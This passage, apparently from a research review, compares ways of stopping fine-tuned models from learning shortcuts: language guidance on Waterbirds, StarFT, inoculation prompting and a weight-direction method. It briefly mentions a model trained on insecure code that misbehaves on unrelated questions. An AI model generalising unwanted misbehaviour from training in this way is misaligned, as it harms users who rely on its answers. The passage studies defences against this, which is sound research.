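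| Group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Landbird on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Accuracy on waterbirds over land improved but stayed very poor. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained network reached 74.9% on the worst group in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. The gains are also not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.5 to 3.8 points in this group. Implicit guidance also used a different optimiser, which may account for some of its gain.

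Explicit guidance had little chance of separating the bird from the background. With two classes, the descriptions add only one new number, the similarity between "waterbird" and "landbird". Images with the same label have the same description, so the network learns to give them similar features, but not which part of the picture those features should come from.

Descriptions of likely shortcuts seem more useful than task descriptions. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP on ImageNet. They used a language model to list possible spurious correlations in image classification, which included backgrounds, textures and resolution. They then wrote captions such as "a photo of a [class] in the mountains" and penalised the network if its responses to these captions moved away from those of the original CLIP. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by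 14.3 points, although the network had not trained on that dataset. The penalty stops fine-tuning from adding to CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, but it cannot remove any reliance CLIP already had.

### What the designer has to know

These methods replace some of the labelling that other remedies require with knowledge about the shortcut.

| Method | What someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Contrastive prior steering | Descriptions of the intended rule and the shortcut |
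| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that makes the model follow the shortcut before training |
| Stratified inoculation prompting | The same prompt, and some examples free of the unwanted behaviour |
| Focus Instruction Tuning | The features, their value in each example and the label each value suggests |
| Explicit language guidance | A description of each class |
| StarFT | A list of likely shortcuts, which a language model can propose |

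Writing a sentence or two takes far less work than giving every training example a group label, but the writer usually has to know the shortcut. The exceptions are explicit guidance, which helped little, and StarFT, which relies on a language model's guesses. Mallen, who helped develop inoculation, writes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that the best inoculation prompts in supervised fine-tuning were quite specific about the misbehaviour, so the designers had to know what form it would take. Even when they know this, a suitable prompt may not exist. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce it, perhaps because the model refused.

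Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find the shortcut in the model's weights, so that nobody has to name it. They fine-tune a model normally and find the strongest direction in which its weights changed, then start again and block changes in that direction. For a model trained on insecure code, this removed all the misbehaviour on unrelated questions and kept 98% of the performance gained on the task. The method relies on the shortcut changing the weights in the same direction in every example, and much more strongly than the task does. If a shortcut has a weaker effect than the task, the method could block the wrong direction.
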